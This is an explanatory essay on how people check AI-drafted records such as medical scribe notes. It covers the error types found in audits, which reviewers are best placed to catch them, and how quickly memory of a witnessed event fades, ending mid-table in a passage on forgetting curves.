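# Checking an AI's summary of events you witnessed: what memory adds and how fast it fades

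## What a reviewer of an AI summary is asked to do

AI systems now write the first draft of many records that people used to write themselves, and a person usually has to approve it before it counts. Much of the evidence on how well this works comes from clinic visits. An AI scribe is software that listens to a physician and patient talk and drafts the note for the medical record. According to a Digital Rights Watch report cited in *Clinicians are using AI scribes, but what happens to your medical data?* (Cullen, 2026), more than 40% of Australian doctors use one.

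O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) describe in *For the record* how an AI-drafted note is usually made. A microphone picks up the conversation, speech-recognition software transcribes it, and a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) drafts a note from the transcript. The physician reads, corrects and approves the draft, which then goes into the patient's record. Other people then rely on the note. A referral letter may repeat it, and billing staff or a second AI tool may work from it. Sorin and Klang (2026) point out in *AI Scribe Safety* that if breathlessness is missing from the note, the next clinician may not know that anyone discussed it.

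The physician's approval therefore matters a lot, but the rules around it are loose. The makers of all seven products that Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) tested in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* require a qualified clinician to review each summary before filing it. In Ontario, though, doctors did not have to attest that they had done so, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). Medical Economics (2026) describes the physician's job as changing from author to editor, and mentions anecdotes of clinicians who do not recognise their own notes. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, followed 31 physicians who tried a scribe at the University of California, Davis, in the summer of 2024. They had editing data for 960 notes, and the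 physician had changed nothing in 143 of them. Some of those drafts presumably needed no changes, but the editing data don't distinguish them from drafts that nobody read.

Other lines of work have similar arrangements. A police officer signs a report that software drafted from body-camera audio. Someone who attended a meeting approves the minutes that an AI assistant took. A programmer who gives a job to an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps by itself, reads the agent's report on what it changed and tested, often without having watched any of the work.

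### What can be wrong with the draft

Suppose a man sees his physician about back pain and mentions that aspirin once gave him hives. The physician examines his back and tells him to take two 500 mg paracetamol tablets up to four times a day. Neither of them mentions his chest. The AI's draft note is fluent and well organised, but it is wrong in three places.

The missing aspirin reaction is an omission, meaning something that happened and matters but does not appear in the summary. In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) found a similar omission when they played 14 simulated visits to five scribe products. Two products left out an aspirin allergy that a pregnant patient had reported. The missing item has to matter, because even a good note leaves out small talk about parking. A reviewer therefore has to judge what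 belongs in the record, and two competent physicians can disagree about that.

The draft also contains the line "denies chest pain". This is a fabrication, something in the summary that did not happen. Papers on AI scribes often call this a hallucination, and Draper and colleagues give nearly the same example, a note containing "no chest pain" when nobody had discussed chest pain.

Finally, the note gives the dose as 500 mg up to four times daily, half of what the physician said. This is a distortion, which means that something that happened was reported wrongly. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes the same halved paracetamol dose in a note from a commercial product. A distortion can also involve the wrong person. One of the Davis drafts attributed a spouse's anxiety medication to the patient. Or a distortion can change how definite something was, as in the most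 serious error in Anderson and colleagues' test, the only one they rated as carrying a risk of death. The physician had called for immediate hospital admission and a specific antibiotic for a patient with pneumonia and sepsis. In the note, admission was something to consider, and antibiotics were to wait until tests confirmed an infection.

### How common the errors are

Researchers at MedStar Health, a US hospital group, turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. Medical residents read the physician's part aloud, with a researcher as the patient, while one of two commercial AI scribes listened. The residents then checked the draft notes for errors. They found 127 errors in 44 drafts, with at least one error in 31 of them (Biro, 2025, *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*). Of the 127 errors, 88 were omissions, which made up 83% of one product's errors and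 54% of the other's. The second product had much more irrelevant or misplaced text. These totals exclude any errors the residents missed, so the true number may well be higher.

Other audits found similar shares of omissions. Anderson and colleagues put omissions at 76% of errors, and Draper and colleagues put them at 84%. *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (Kernberg, Gold and Mohan, 2024) reported the highest figure, 86%, for a general chatbot model that is now long out of date. The published range is 54% to 86%. Fox and colleagues tested products on sale in the summer of 2026 and found at least one verified failure in 31% of notes. Their strict counting standard left omissions at only 23% of the failures.

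In the Draper audit, omissions were milder on average than other errors, but so common that they made up most of the serious ones. Four doctors rated every error from 1 to 5 for clinical severity. About 19% of the fabrications and 18% of the factual inaccuracies were serious, with an average rating of 4 or more, compared with 5.3% of the omissions. But roughly 838 of every 1,000 errors were omissions, so about 44 of every 1,000 were serious omissions, while about 30 were serious fabrications or inaccuracies. A reviewer who caught every fabrication and inaccuracy but no omissions would still miss about 60% of the serious errors.

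The Ontario figures are evidence against the idea that one bad product explains these problems. The province's purchasing agency gave every bidder the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals read the notes their products produced. Of the 20 products that won approval, nine fabricated content, 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes. The vendors had produced the notes offline, where, as the auditor observed, they could have run the recordings several times.

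### Where the reviewer stands

The physician in the back-pain visit is a witness reviewer because she was there and can check the draft against her memory of the visit. The patient can do the same if he sees the note. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) includes several accounts from patients who noticed mistakes that the professional had missed. In one, a patient who worked in healthcare had to point out a wrong diagnosis. The accounts come from 44 stories that people volunteered, so they show that patients sometimes catch such mistakes but are little evidence of how often.

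A colleague who covers for the physician the next day and reads the note is an outside reviewer, because he was not in the room and has no recording or transcript. The label describes what a person has access to, so it applies however senior or skilled he is.

If that colleague has the transcript, he becomes a source-holding reviewer, someone who was not there but can look things up. Draper and colleagues worked this way, comparing each summary with a transcript that a person had validated. A source-holding reviewer is in the best position to settle a disputed detail, but the checking takes time and the source often isn't available. O'Kane and colleagues note that products differ in how long they keep audio and transcripts, and that automatic deletion is the preferred practice where appropriate. Once both are deleted, the only record of the visit besides the summary is what the physician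 and the patient remember.

### What the check demands of memory

Psychologists distinguish recall, which is producing a detail unaided, from recognition, which is judging whether a detail you are shown is right. If someone asks the physician which medicines her patient reacts badly to, she has to recall the answer. She only has to recognise it if someone shows her the words "hives with aspirin", which is usually easier because the words help bring the memory back.

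People also remember the meaning of a conversation (gist memory) somewhat separately from its exact words and numbers (verbatim memory), and the gist tends to last longer. By evening the physician may remember that she gave ordinary painkiller advice for a bad back but have forgotten the phrase "two tablets". The halved dose then looks fine to her because it fits the gist, and only the verbatim memory would have contradicted it.

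When she reads the draft, she can compare "Denies chest pain" with what she remembers, and she has some chance of noticing that the subject never came up. The wrong dose is also on the page for her to check. The aspirin reaction is missing, and unless the note has an empty space under a heading for allergies, nothing in the text will prompt her to look for it. She catches that error only if she recalls the remark unprompted. Biro uses this reasoning to explain why omissions may be the hardest errors for clinicians to find, and adds that the recall may be harder still for a physician who reviews her notes after seeing several more patients. Anderson and colleagues argue similarly that correcting an omission takes recall as well as recognition.

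The argument is persuasive but untested in these papers. Neither team planted errors of each kind in notes and measured how many the physicians caught. The Taylor pilot offers some indirect support. Its physicians checked draft notes of their own visits, typically about four hours afterwards, and omissions made up 64 of the 142 problems they flagged, or 45%. That is below the 54% to 86% in the other audits, as one would expect if people working from memory miss many omissions. But the difference could have other causes. The survey recorded only whether a note contained any omission, so a note with five counted once, and the pilot used a different product on real visits.

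Recognition can also fail. To reject "denies chest pain", the physician must notice that she doesn't remember the topic coming up, which may be hard because she has probably put the phrase in hundreds of notes herself. Draper and colleagues warn clinicians about such insertions, which sound plausible even though nobody said them.

*LLM judges*, language models that grade or check another system's output, have a similar weakness. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that they verify what is in the output but not what is missing from it. They did better when asked for a separate verdict on each item in a list of facts than when asked an open question about what was missing. This suggests that human forgetting is only part of the reason omissions are hard to catch, because any checker who starts from the note will focus on what is in it.

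### Detection rates and the witness advantage

Comparing reviewers takes two numbers. The detection rate is the share of real errors that a reviewer flags. The false alarm rate is the share of correct statements that the reviewer flags by mistake. The second is necessary because a reviewer who objects to every line will catch all the fabrications and distortions while being no use to anyone. (That reviewer will still miss every omission, since there is no line to object to.)

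The value of having been there is then the difference between two detection rates, for the same errors and at the same delay:

$$A(t) = D_{\text{witness}}(t) - D_{\text{outside}}(t)$$

Here *t* is the review delay, the time between the event and the check, and *A* is the witness advantage. Suppose a set of notes contains 20 errors. If the physicians who held the visits flag 12 of them and colleagues who weren't there flag 5, the detection rates are 0.60 and 0.25, so *A* is 0.35. The outside reviewers' rate should hardly change as the delay grows, because they have no memory of the visit. The witnesses' rate should fall as their memory fades, so the advantage should shrink.

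These figures should be calculated separately for each type of error, because a pooled rate depends on the mix of errors. A physician who catches 40% of omissions and 80% of other errors would have different overall rates for the two products in Biro's audit, even with the same memory and care. She would catch 47% of all errors in notes from the first product, where 83% of errors were omissions, and 58% in notes from the second, where 54% were omissions.

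A reviewer who wasn't present can still catch some errors from the text alone. A few are absurd, such as a patient's temperature of 13.7°C, which Fox and colleagues came across. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that a scribe in a Dutch-language cardiology clinic turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into the Dutch for "plant care", and the heart drug nebivolol into a remark that the patient was having no fun. Other errors contradict the text around them, as when a patient is named John Smith and also described as a 32-year-old woman. Even an omission can be noticeable, as when a note has a page of treatment advice but no diagnosis.

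The back-pain note has none of these giveaways. Many patients with back pain deny chest pain, 500 mg is a normal tablet size, and a colleague reading the note the next morning has no reason to wonder about aspirin.

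## Who should review: what witnesses catch and outsiders miss

The colleague who reads the back-pain note the next morning has only the text and his medical training. The closest test of reviewers in that position is a simulation that Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, although it used replies to patients' messages instead of visit notes. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area each reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. One misspelled the name of a medication, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

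PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports that its 20 physicians missed, on average, two thirds of the faulty drafts. Only one physician corrected all four. At least 13 missed each error, and 15 missed the ketoacidosis error. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent each faulty draft without changing a word, so for every error at least four physicians edited the draft but left the mistake in. Trust in fluent drafts may be part of the reason, since 90% of the physicians said afterwards that they trusted the AI's performance.

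PcMED Project describes the physicians as working from the patients' messages and the drafts, and neither account mentions access to medical records. Records might not have helped much, since a physician can recognise ketoacidosis from the symptoms a parent describes and doesn't need a chart to know that vaccination advice is out of date. That gave these physicians an advantage over the colleague with the back-pain note, who has nothing in front of him that contradicts a 500 mg dose. Outside reviewers would probably catch fewer than a third of errors like that one, though a simulation with no real patients may also have made people less careful than usual.

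One result seems to count against the idea that omissions are the hardest errors to find. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a planted-error study by Biro's group, apparently this one, in which physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors. But the drafts in that study left out a medical warning, and a physician can tell from the symptoms that a warning is needed. If a note about back pain leaves out that aspirin once gave the patient hives, nobody can detect the omission from the note alone.

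### With the source to hand

A reviewer who has the source can look up the aspirin remark if he notices that the note lacks it. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, measured how often clinicians notice such omissions. CARE is software that marks unsupported sentences in a medical summary and important source sentences that the summary seems to omit. Three clinicians completed 75 reviews, 38 of them without the software. In each review, the clinician had the source, either a visit transcript or a hospital record, and highlighted important content missing from the AI's summary before editing it.

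Without the software, they found 50.4% of the omissions. They had the source open, were looking specifically for missing content, and spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each document, far longer than most physicians could spend on a routine note.

The figure depends on who decides what counts as an omission. In this study, a language model, GPT-5, labelled which source sentences were important and whether the summary covered them. It labelled nearly half of all the sentences in the hospital records as important and missing. A clinician who passed over some of these may have read them and judged them unimportant. Two clinicians who independently labelled a sample of the visit transcripts also disagreed fairly often about which omissions mattered, scoring 0.72 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. The reviewing clinicians therefore probably found more than half of what they themselves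 would have called omissions.

With the software on, the clinicians' highlights and the software's flags together covered 79.0% of the omissions. Coverage from the clinicians' highlights alone rose only to 60.3%, a gain small enough to be due to chance. In an automated check of the edited summaries, both groups had reduced omissions by similar amounts, so the extra flags did not clearly lead to better summaries.

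An older experiment tested how well people catch wrong content, rather than missing content. In *GENAUDIT*, Krishna, Wallace and colleagues (2024) asked people to check AI summaries of BBC news articles against the articles themselves. The researchers used GPT-3.5-turbo, now long out of date, to write the summaries and then to insert errors. Readers found 62.2% of the errors on their own and 79.4% when a tool highlighted doubtful phrases and the relevant evidence.

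The tool and the model are outdated, but the figure for unaided readers is still somewhat useful because it measures human performance. It probably overstates how well people do, since the four readers were the best performers out of 23 who took a qualifying test, and a news article is short and clearly written compared with a transcript of two people talking over each other. However, the readers had only three minutes per summary and might have found more with more time.

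### Having been there

The physicians in the University of California, Davis pilot checked notes of visits they had conducted. Taylor and colleagues asked each of the 31 physicians to rate about 20 draft notes, but the median physician rated 11. The ratings cover 356 of the 7,545 notes the scribe produced. The physicians reported omissions in 18% of the rated notes and hallucinations in 11.5%. In another 9.3%, they found real information from the visit that was wrongly included or credited to the wrong person. In about two thirds of the rated notes, they found no problems worth a severity score.

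Their examples show errors that a witness can catch but that would read well to someone who had not been in the room. One note contained an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician had not proposed. Another listed a blood test as due in one week, when the physician had asked for it one week before the next appointment. A third attributed the physician's comment about side effects to the patient.

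The physicians' reports do not give a detection rate, because nobody compared the 356 notes with recordings to find what the physicians had missed. The survey also defined an omission as something the physician would have included if writing the note personally, which excluded any remark the physician had forgotten.

The pilot's editing figures are even harder to interpret. The median physician edit changed 9.0% of the AI's words, and averages for individual physicians ran from 1.9% to 69.3%. The heaviest editors may not have been the most careful reviewers, because physicians in the message simulation edited drafts and left the errors in. Some heavy editing is presumably a matter of style. And correcting "one tablet" to "two tablets" doubles the dose but barely affects the percentage, because it changes only one word.

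#### Patients as reviewers

The patient also witnesses the visit. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care*, surveyed patients at three US health systems that let people read their visit notes online. The survey took place in 2017, before AI scribes were common, so the errors were mostly the clinicians' own. Of 22,889 patients who had read at least one note, 4,830 (21.1%) said they had found a mistake, and about 42% of those considered the mistake serious.

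Several of the mistakes are much like those AI scribes make. One patient complained that a cardiologist kept recording denials of symptoms he had never asked about, the same error as a scribe's "denies chest pain". The researchers sorted 356 reports of very serious mistakes by type. In 24, the note recorded a conversation, such as counselling about risks, that never took place as the patient remembered it. Another 24 concerned the physical examination, including examinations that patients said nobody had done. Patients could be wrong about this, but Bell and colleagues point to a study that compared physicians' notes with secret recordings made by actors posing as patients, and it also found that some of what the notes recorded had not happened.

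Patients also know things that the physician can only take on trust, such as which operations they have had, which medicines they have stopped taking and which eye is due for surgery. In the back-pain example, the man knows about his reaction to aspirin even if he has forgotten mentioning it. He is a better reviewer than the physician for this kind of error because he doesn't need to remember the visit.

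None of this gives a detection rate either. The survey asked whether patients had ever found a mistake, so the answer depends on how many notes they had read. Of those who had read one note, 9.9% said yes, compared with 27% of those who had read four or more. Only 21.7% of the people invited replied, and nobody checked the reported errors against the records.

Other surveys give quite different figures. Lear, Freise and colleagues (2022), in *Patients’ Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors*, found that 17.8% of 445 users of a UK records portal had noticed errors. In *Assessment of Patients’ Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information*, the share was 12.4% of 210 patients, though the researchers did not know the true error rate. In a Swedish survey, *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record*, about half of 3,131 mental health patients reported an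 error and about a third an omission. The three surveys covered health records in general, and a long record gives a patient more chances to find something wrong than a single visit note does.

A patient who finds an error may also keep quiet about it. In the Swedish survey, 41% of the mental health patients who had found an error or omission did nothing. Some of Bell's respondents had tried for months to get a correction. In the UK survey, 61% of patients wanted a way to flag errors to their health professional. This suggests that an organisation can get more out of patient review by giving patients a way to report mistakes and replying when they do.

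#### The nap that never happened

A study of one household shows in more detail how a witness catches an error. Li, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?*, gave a smartwatch to an 81-year-old woman who lived alone and put sensors in her apartment. Each day a language model turned the data into a short summary for her son. She received it about an hour before he did and could delete any sentence or send him a message with it.

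In July 2026 she wrote to her son, "Monday I did NOT take a nap as I was at the doctor's." She added that she did not have yoga on Mondays. The summary had reported both a nap and a yoga class. She normally napped in the early afternoon, and the researchers had recently added her routines to the model's instructions because earlier summaries had left out too much of her day. They think the model interpreted some motion in the data at about that time as her usual nap. The yoga class came from her residence's activity calendar and was real, but she had not gone.

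Her son could not have caught this error, since he would have expected a nap. A researcher was screening every summary before release at the time and let this one through, although the screening was meant to stop clearly irrelevant content and was probably not a line-by-line check. Someone who compared the summary with the sensor data could have found that the data did not support a nap, but only the woman knew she had been at the doctor's.

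She was not always right. Early in the study she told the researchers that the summaries were inaccurate, but when they went through several days together, she confirmed only one factual error, about whether she had gone back to sleep one morning. The overall impression had bothered her. Nearly all the sensors were indoors, so the summaries were full of kitchen visits and sitting down, with little about walking the dog. Each of those sentences was true, but together they made her look as if she did nothing all day. Her complaint was fair, even though flagging those sentences would have counted as false alarms. A reviewer who checked each sentence against the sensor data would have passed them all.

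This was one healthy woman who said she enjoyed looking for the model's mistakes, so the study cannot show how often older people catch errors like these.

### What the transcript does not hold

A transcript contains most or all of the words people said. Suppose the man with back pain had pointed to his left side and said "it hurts here", and the AI's note put the pain on the right. A reviewer with only the transcript couldn't tell which side he meant, but the physician saw him point. She also felt his muscles tighten when she pressed on his back. The transcript won't show this unless she described it aloud.

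AI scribes can also add physical findings when there were none. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that two of three commercial scribes wrote physical examinations into notes of telephone consultations, by recording what the patient said as something the clinician observed. The clinician on the call would know immediately that she hadn't examined the patient, but a colleague reading the note later might take the findings as real.

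Sensor data have the same gap. On a day when the woman in Li and colleagues' study was miserable with a cough and fever, the summary described her as restful because she had been sitting still. Another summary reported that she woke at 4 a.m., and she suspected her dog had jumped off the bed during a storm.

Witnesses can also catch subtler omissions, such as a hesitation. If a patient pauses and says "um, most days" when the physician asks whether he takes his tablets, a tidied transcript may contain only "most days", and the note may say that he takes them daily. The physician who heard the pause has reason to question that, and may also remember the answer better because of the hesitation. *Linguistic features of spontaneous speech predict conversational recall* (Diachek and Brown-Schmidt, 2024) studied 59 pairs of people in conversation and found that both speakers and listeners were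 more likely to recall remarks that contained "um" or "uh", and remarks that drew an "ok" or "yeah" from the listener.

### Why two witnesses remember different things

Diachek and Brown-Schmidt note that people in earlier studies could recall only a limited part of a conversation after a delay. In their own experiment, people remembered what they had said better than what their partner had said. This suggests that after a clinic visit, the physician will be better at checking the summary of her advice, and the patient better at checking the summary of the symptoms he described. That is a reason to expect two witnesses to catch more errors than one, but it is an inference, because participants recalled conversations and did not check summaries.

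Here is how it might work out for the back-pain note, with the pain on the wrong side as a fourth error:

| Error in the draft | Physician | Patient | Colleague with the note only | Colleague with the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin reaction missing | May have forgotten his remark | Knows his own history | Cannot tell | Can find it if he looks for omissions |
| "Denies chest pain" added | May pass a familiar phrase | May remember that nobody asked | Cannot tell | Can see that nobody asked |
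| Paracetamol dose halved | Best placed, since the advice was hers | May remember only "painkillers" | Cannot tell | Can look it up |
| Pain on the wrong side | Saw him point | Knows where it hurts | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |

The physician usually reviews the note, but the table suggests that she is least likely to notice if it omits the aspirin reaction, the kind of remark a later prescriber would most need. A patient who read the note would have a good chance of supplying it.

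Sometimes a bystander is also present, such as a relative, a nurse or a medical student who sat in without saying much. Bystanders lack the memory advantage that speakers have for their own words, and they can't easily interrupt to ask what someone meant. But they don't have to plan what to say next, which may leave them more attention for listening, and their memory should be less skewed toward one speaker. Diachek and Brown-Schmidt's experiment had no bystanders, so it can't show whether a silent student would be a better or worse reviewer than the physician.

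### Witnesses with a stake

One objection to relying on witnesses is that they have an interest in what the record says. A physician is safer from complaints if the note says she explained a treatment's risks, so if the AI adds that line without any basis, she has a reason to leave it in. One patient in Bell and colleagues' survey accused a provider of recording a discussion of risks and benefits when all he had done was mention how many such injections he had given.

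Patients have their own reasons to want their notes changed. Some of Bell's respondents objected to notes about drinking, drug use or missed appointments. One had been sober for six years and was still recorded as a social drinker, so the complaint looks justified. But a patient who did drink heavily might make the same complaint, and someone reading the note could not tell which patient was right.

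The woman with the sensors deleted ten sentences over three months. One was about a rise in her heart rate. She did not say it was false, and the researchers connect the deletion with her wish not to worry her son. Her son realised that if a summary seemed thin, she might have removed something, and he would have no way of knowing. He said he didn't mind this, but a hospital or a court would.

This is a real problem, but it affects some lines much more than others. Hardly anyone gains from recording the wrong knee or half the dose. An outside reviewer has no stake in these details either, but doesn't know them, so replacing the witness would lose a great deal of information to solve a problem that arises mainly with statements about consent, blame, examinations performed and personal habits. For those statements, it makes sense to ask a second witness whose interests differ or to check the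 recording. It also helps if the system keeps the original sentence and shows who removed it, so that the next reader can tell a correction from a cover-up.

### Choosing the reviewer

Subtracting one study's rate from another's would be meaningless because the studies measured different things. The physicians in the message simulation caught about 33% of the faulty drafts, and the Davis physicians found problems in about 32% of their notes. The first figure is the share of known errors that reviewers caught, while the second is the share of notes in which reviewers saw anything wrong. The material and methods also differed. The simulation used medical advice, Bedi and colleagues counted omissions by a language model's standard, and Krishna and colleagues inserted errors into news summaries. None of the witness studies counted the errors that the witnesses missed. Measuring the witness advantage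 would require an experiment, still missing, in which witnesses and outsiders check the same notes at the same delay.

The choice of reviewer therefore has to depend mostly on what each person could know. For a clinic visit, the physician should check the draft first, because she knows what she found on examination and what she meant to advise. The patient should check it next, especially the allergies, medical history and any answers attributed to him, and should have a simple way to report mistakes. If a transcript exists, someone should use it to look for omissions, since the physician and patient may both have forgotten the same remark. The clinicians in Bedi and colleagues' study missed about half the omissions even with the source open, so the reviewer needs enough time for this step, and it makes most sense for notes where a missing fact could do serious harm.

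A colleague who has only the note can still catch bad medical advice, but his signature should not count as confirmation that the events in the note happened.

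## How soon to review: the rate at which memory of events fades

The physician in the back-pain visit has an advantage over her colleague only while she remembers the visit. No experiment has yet shown how fast witnesses lose the ability to find errors in an AI summary, so the best evidence comes from research on memory itself. Psychologists have people hold a conversation, watch a film or tour an exhibition, and then test what they remember after a delay. They call this delay the retention interval, and it corresponds to the review delay, the time between witnessing events and checking the summary.

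### How much of a conversation people can recall

Stafford, Burggraf and Sharkey (1987) found that people could recall only about 10% of a conversation they had just had, and 4% a month later. The same people seem to have taken both tests. Recalling something once tends to protect the memory, so people who hadn't taken the first test might have forgotten more.

Researchers usually score these tests by counting idea units, the smallest pieces of a conversation that carry information or feeling. "I used to take aspirin, but it gave me hives" would count as about two. Small talk counts too, which is one reason that recalling 10% of idea units does not mean a physician would miss 90% of the omissions in a note. Details that belong in a medical record are probably more memorable than the average remark, and the draft's headings and topics will remind her of some of them.

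The percentages also depend heavily on the method. Brown-Schmidt, Jaeger and colleagues (2024), in *Remembering conversation in group settings*, recorded 60 five-minute conversations among groups of three young adults. Two talked while the third played computer chess nearby, and they rotated roles. Participants then watched a 20-minute video about astrophysics and took a surprise memory test. They recalled 30% of the idea units they had spoken, 23% of those spoken to them, and 12% of those they had overheard.

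Earlier studies that Brown-Schmidt and colleagues review differ just as much. In one, people recalled 16.7% of their own remarks and 12.7% of their partner's after a week. In another, the figures were 5.6% and 2.6% after only three or four days. People in the first study remembered more after a week than Stafford's participants did immediately. Forgetting can therefore be measured only within a single study, not by comparing a short-delay figure from one study with a long-delay figure from another. In Stafford's study, recall fell by 60% of the original amount over a month.

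The low figure for overhearers matters when choosing a reviewer. A nurse who prepares equipment while the physician and patient talk may have taken in much less of the conversation than either of them, even though she was in the room. But the chess players were busy with something else, so the result may not apply to a medical student who sat and listened.

Stafford's participants also recalled more of what their partners had said than of what they had said themselves, the reverse of the usual finding. Brown-Schmidt and colleagues mention that this may be because people in a casual chat find their own remarks too trivial to report. A clinic visit is more serious, so people there probably recall more of their own remarks than of the other person's.

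### Wording, statements and the general situation

Listeners can forget the exact form of a sentence within seconds and still know what it meant. In *Sentence Memory*, Kintsch, Welsch and colleagues (1990) analysed an experiment that tested memory for sentences over as long as four days. People read 18 short stories about familiar routines, such as going to the movies. Separate groups then judged whether they had seen particular sentences before, one group immediately and the others after 40 minutes, two days or four days.

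Some of the test sentences came word for word from the story. Others were paraphrases, which kept the meaning but changed a word or the word order. Others were inferences, which the story had not stated but a reader would naturally assume. For instance, if Nick looks in the newspaper to see what is playing, he presumably wants to see a film. There were also new sentences, only some of which fit the story.

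Comparisons between these sentences separate three levels of memory. A reader who can tell an original sentence from its paraphrase remembers the wording. A reader who can tell a paraphrase from an inference remembers what the story stated. A reader who finds an inference more familiar than a new sentence that merely fits the story remembers the situation the story describes.

Memory for the wording was detectable only in the immediate test. Memory for what the story had stated was strong at first and weakened over the four days, but did not disappear. Memory for the situation stayed high throughout. In the immediate test, readers wanted good evidence before saying they had seen a sentence, but after four days they accepted much weaker evidence.

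A physician who reads "denies chest pain" four days after the visit is in a similar position to a reader looking at an inference. Physicians often ask about chest pain, so the line fits the visit, and by then she may accept it because it seems familiar. The halved paracetamol dose differs from the one she stated, so she has some chance of catching that error for days, but the chance shrinks over time.

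These were written stories about predictable events, and Kintsch and colleagues caution that rates of forgetting depend on the material and the task. In other experiments, people have remembered wording for a long time or forgotten the situation. But the general pattern does recur. *The semantic structure of events consistently influences episodic memory recall over time* (Melega, Samson and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which people forgot peripheral details, such as how things looked, faster than the main events of a story over a week or a month. A detail that is peripheral to the story of a visit can still be medically important, like the old aspirin reaction, which had no bearing on the man's back pain.

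### What people still recall is mostly right

Forgetting a detail is different from remembering it wrongly. In *The Truth Is Out There*, Diamond, Armson and Levine (2020) tested memory for real events with verifiable details. According to TheScienceBreaker's *How accurate is our memory?*, the events were a mask-fitting procedure for hospital staff and an audio-guided art tour. Participants described the events two days to two years later.

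The Association for Psychological Science reports that participants recalled about 25% of the experience at best, and that they recalled less as time passed. But 93% to 95% of the details they did recall were correct, and this share did not fall with time. Baycrest's *Memory is Surprisingly Accurate* reports that about 400 academics, some of them memory scientists, had guessed an accuracy of 40% at best.

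In *Retention interval and eyewitness memory for events and personal identifying attributes*, Ebbesen and Rienick (1998) also found that people who had interacted with a stranger recalled fewer correct facts about the event as the delay grew, while the percentage of recalled facts that were wrong stayed constant.

A late objection therefore deserves more weight than a late approval. If the physician says without prompting, three weeks after the visit, that she told the patient to take two tablets, she is probably right and someone should look into it. If she reads the note three weeks later and has no objections, that is only weak evidence that the note is correct, because by then she has forgotten most of what could have contradicted it.

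Accuracy does not always hold. Stafford's participants were less accurate after a month and reported more inferences. Hsu, Gross and colleagues (2023), in *Look into my eyes*, interviewed people about a five-minute video either one day or six weeks after they watched it. In free recall, people gave an average of 67.5 correct details and 4.8 errors after a day, compared with 37.1 correct details and 6.0 errors after six weeks. Errors therefore rose from about 7% of the details to 14%, mainly because people recalled fewer correct details.

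A more serious problem is that people in these studies could mostly choose what to report, so someone describing an art tour could leave out anything she wasn't sure about. A reviewer checking a draft has to judge every line, because leaving one alone amounts to approving it. Her task is closer to answering a list of questions, and people are less accurate when they have to do that.

In *Long Retention Intervals Impair the Confidence-Accuracy Relationship for Eyewitness Recall*, Spearing and Wade showed 611 adults a video of a staged car theft or mugging and asked 15 questions about it, such as what colour the stolen car was. People who answered about ten minutes later got 66% of their answers right, compared with 48% for those who answered after a week and 43% for those who answered after a month. These figures leave out "don't know" responses, which rose only from 5% to 8%, so most people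 who had forgotten an answer apparently gave one anyway.

According to TheScienceBreaker, another condition of the Diamond result is that the participants received no misleading information or leading questions. A draft with errors is misleading information, and the reviewer reads it while trying to remember.

### Confidence after a long delay

Asking reviewers how sure they are works reasonably well at first as a way to allow for forgetting, but less well after a month. In Spearing and Wade's experiment, people rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%. The relationship between confidence and accuracy was similar after ten minutes and after a week. After a month, answers given with 80% to 100% confidence were right only 60% to 70% of the time.

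Such answers were rare by then, at 317 of about 2,850. People's average confidence fell further than their accuracy, from 69% to 39% after a week and 33% after a month, while accuracy fell from 66% to 48% and 43%. So people who waited were too doubtful overall, but too sure of the answers they still felt certain about.

Spearing and Wade think this may be because people judge an answer by how easily it comes to mind. In the immediate test, quick answers were somewhat more likely to be correct. After a week or a month there was no reliable link between speed and accuracy, but people still felt more confident in their quick answers. The study's measure of speed was crude, so it may have missed a weak link.

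Both mistakes could affect a review. A physician who vaguely remembers recommending two tablets may defer to a well-written note that lists one, even though her memory is correct. And if two witnesses disagree about a visit from a month ago, the more confident one should not automatically be believed. It would be sensible to record the date of the review with any statement of confidence, so that a later reader can judge how reliable that confidence is.

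### The shape of the forgetting curve

If memory faded at a constant percentage rate, a day's delay would cost the same proportion of what was left whenever it came. With Stafford's figures of 10% at once and 4% after 30 days, the loss would be about 3% a day. But forgetting usually starts fast and slows down, and researchers often describe it with a power function:

$$R(t) = a(1+t)^{-c}$$

Here *R(t)* is the share of the event that a person can recall after a delay *t*, *a* is the share at the start, and *c* controls how steeply recall falls. The proportional rate of loss is *c*/(1 + *t*), which shrinks as *t* grows.

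Stafford's two figures are enough to work out *c*. At the start, *t* is zero and *R* is 0.10, so *a* is 0.10. With *t* in days, the second figure gives 0.10 × 31^(−*c*) = 0.04, so 31^(−*c*) is 0.4 and *c* is ln(2.5)/ln(31), or about 0.27. On this curve, a person has lost 17% of what she could originally recall after one day and 43% after a week. Between day 7 and day 8 she loses only about 3% of what is left.

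However, nothing in the data requires *t* to be in days. Thirty days are 720 hours, and with *t* in hours *c* becomes ln(2.5)/ln(721), or about 0.14. The curve still passes through both of Stafford's figures, but the loss after one day is now 36% instead of 17%. The table gives the loss as a share of what people could recall at the start:

| Delay | *t* in days (*c* ≈ 0.27) | *t* in hours (*c* ≈ 0.14) | *t* in minutes (*c* ≈ 0.09) |
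|---|---|---|---|
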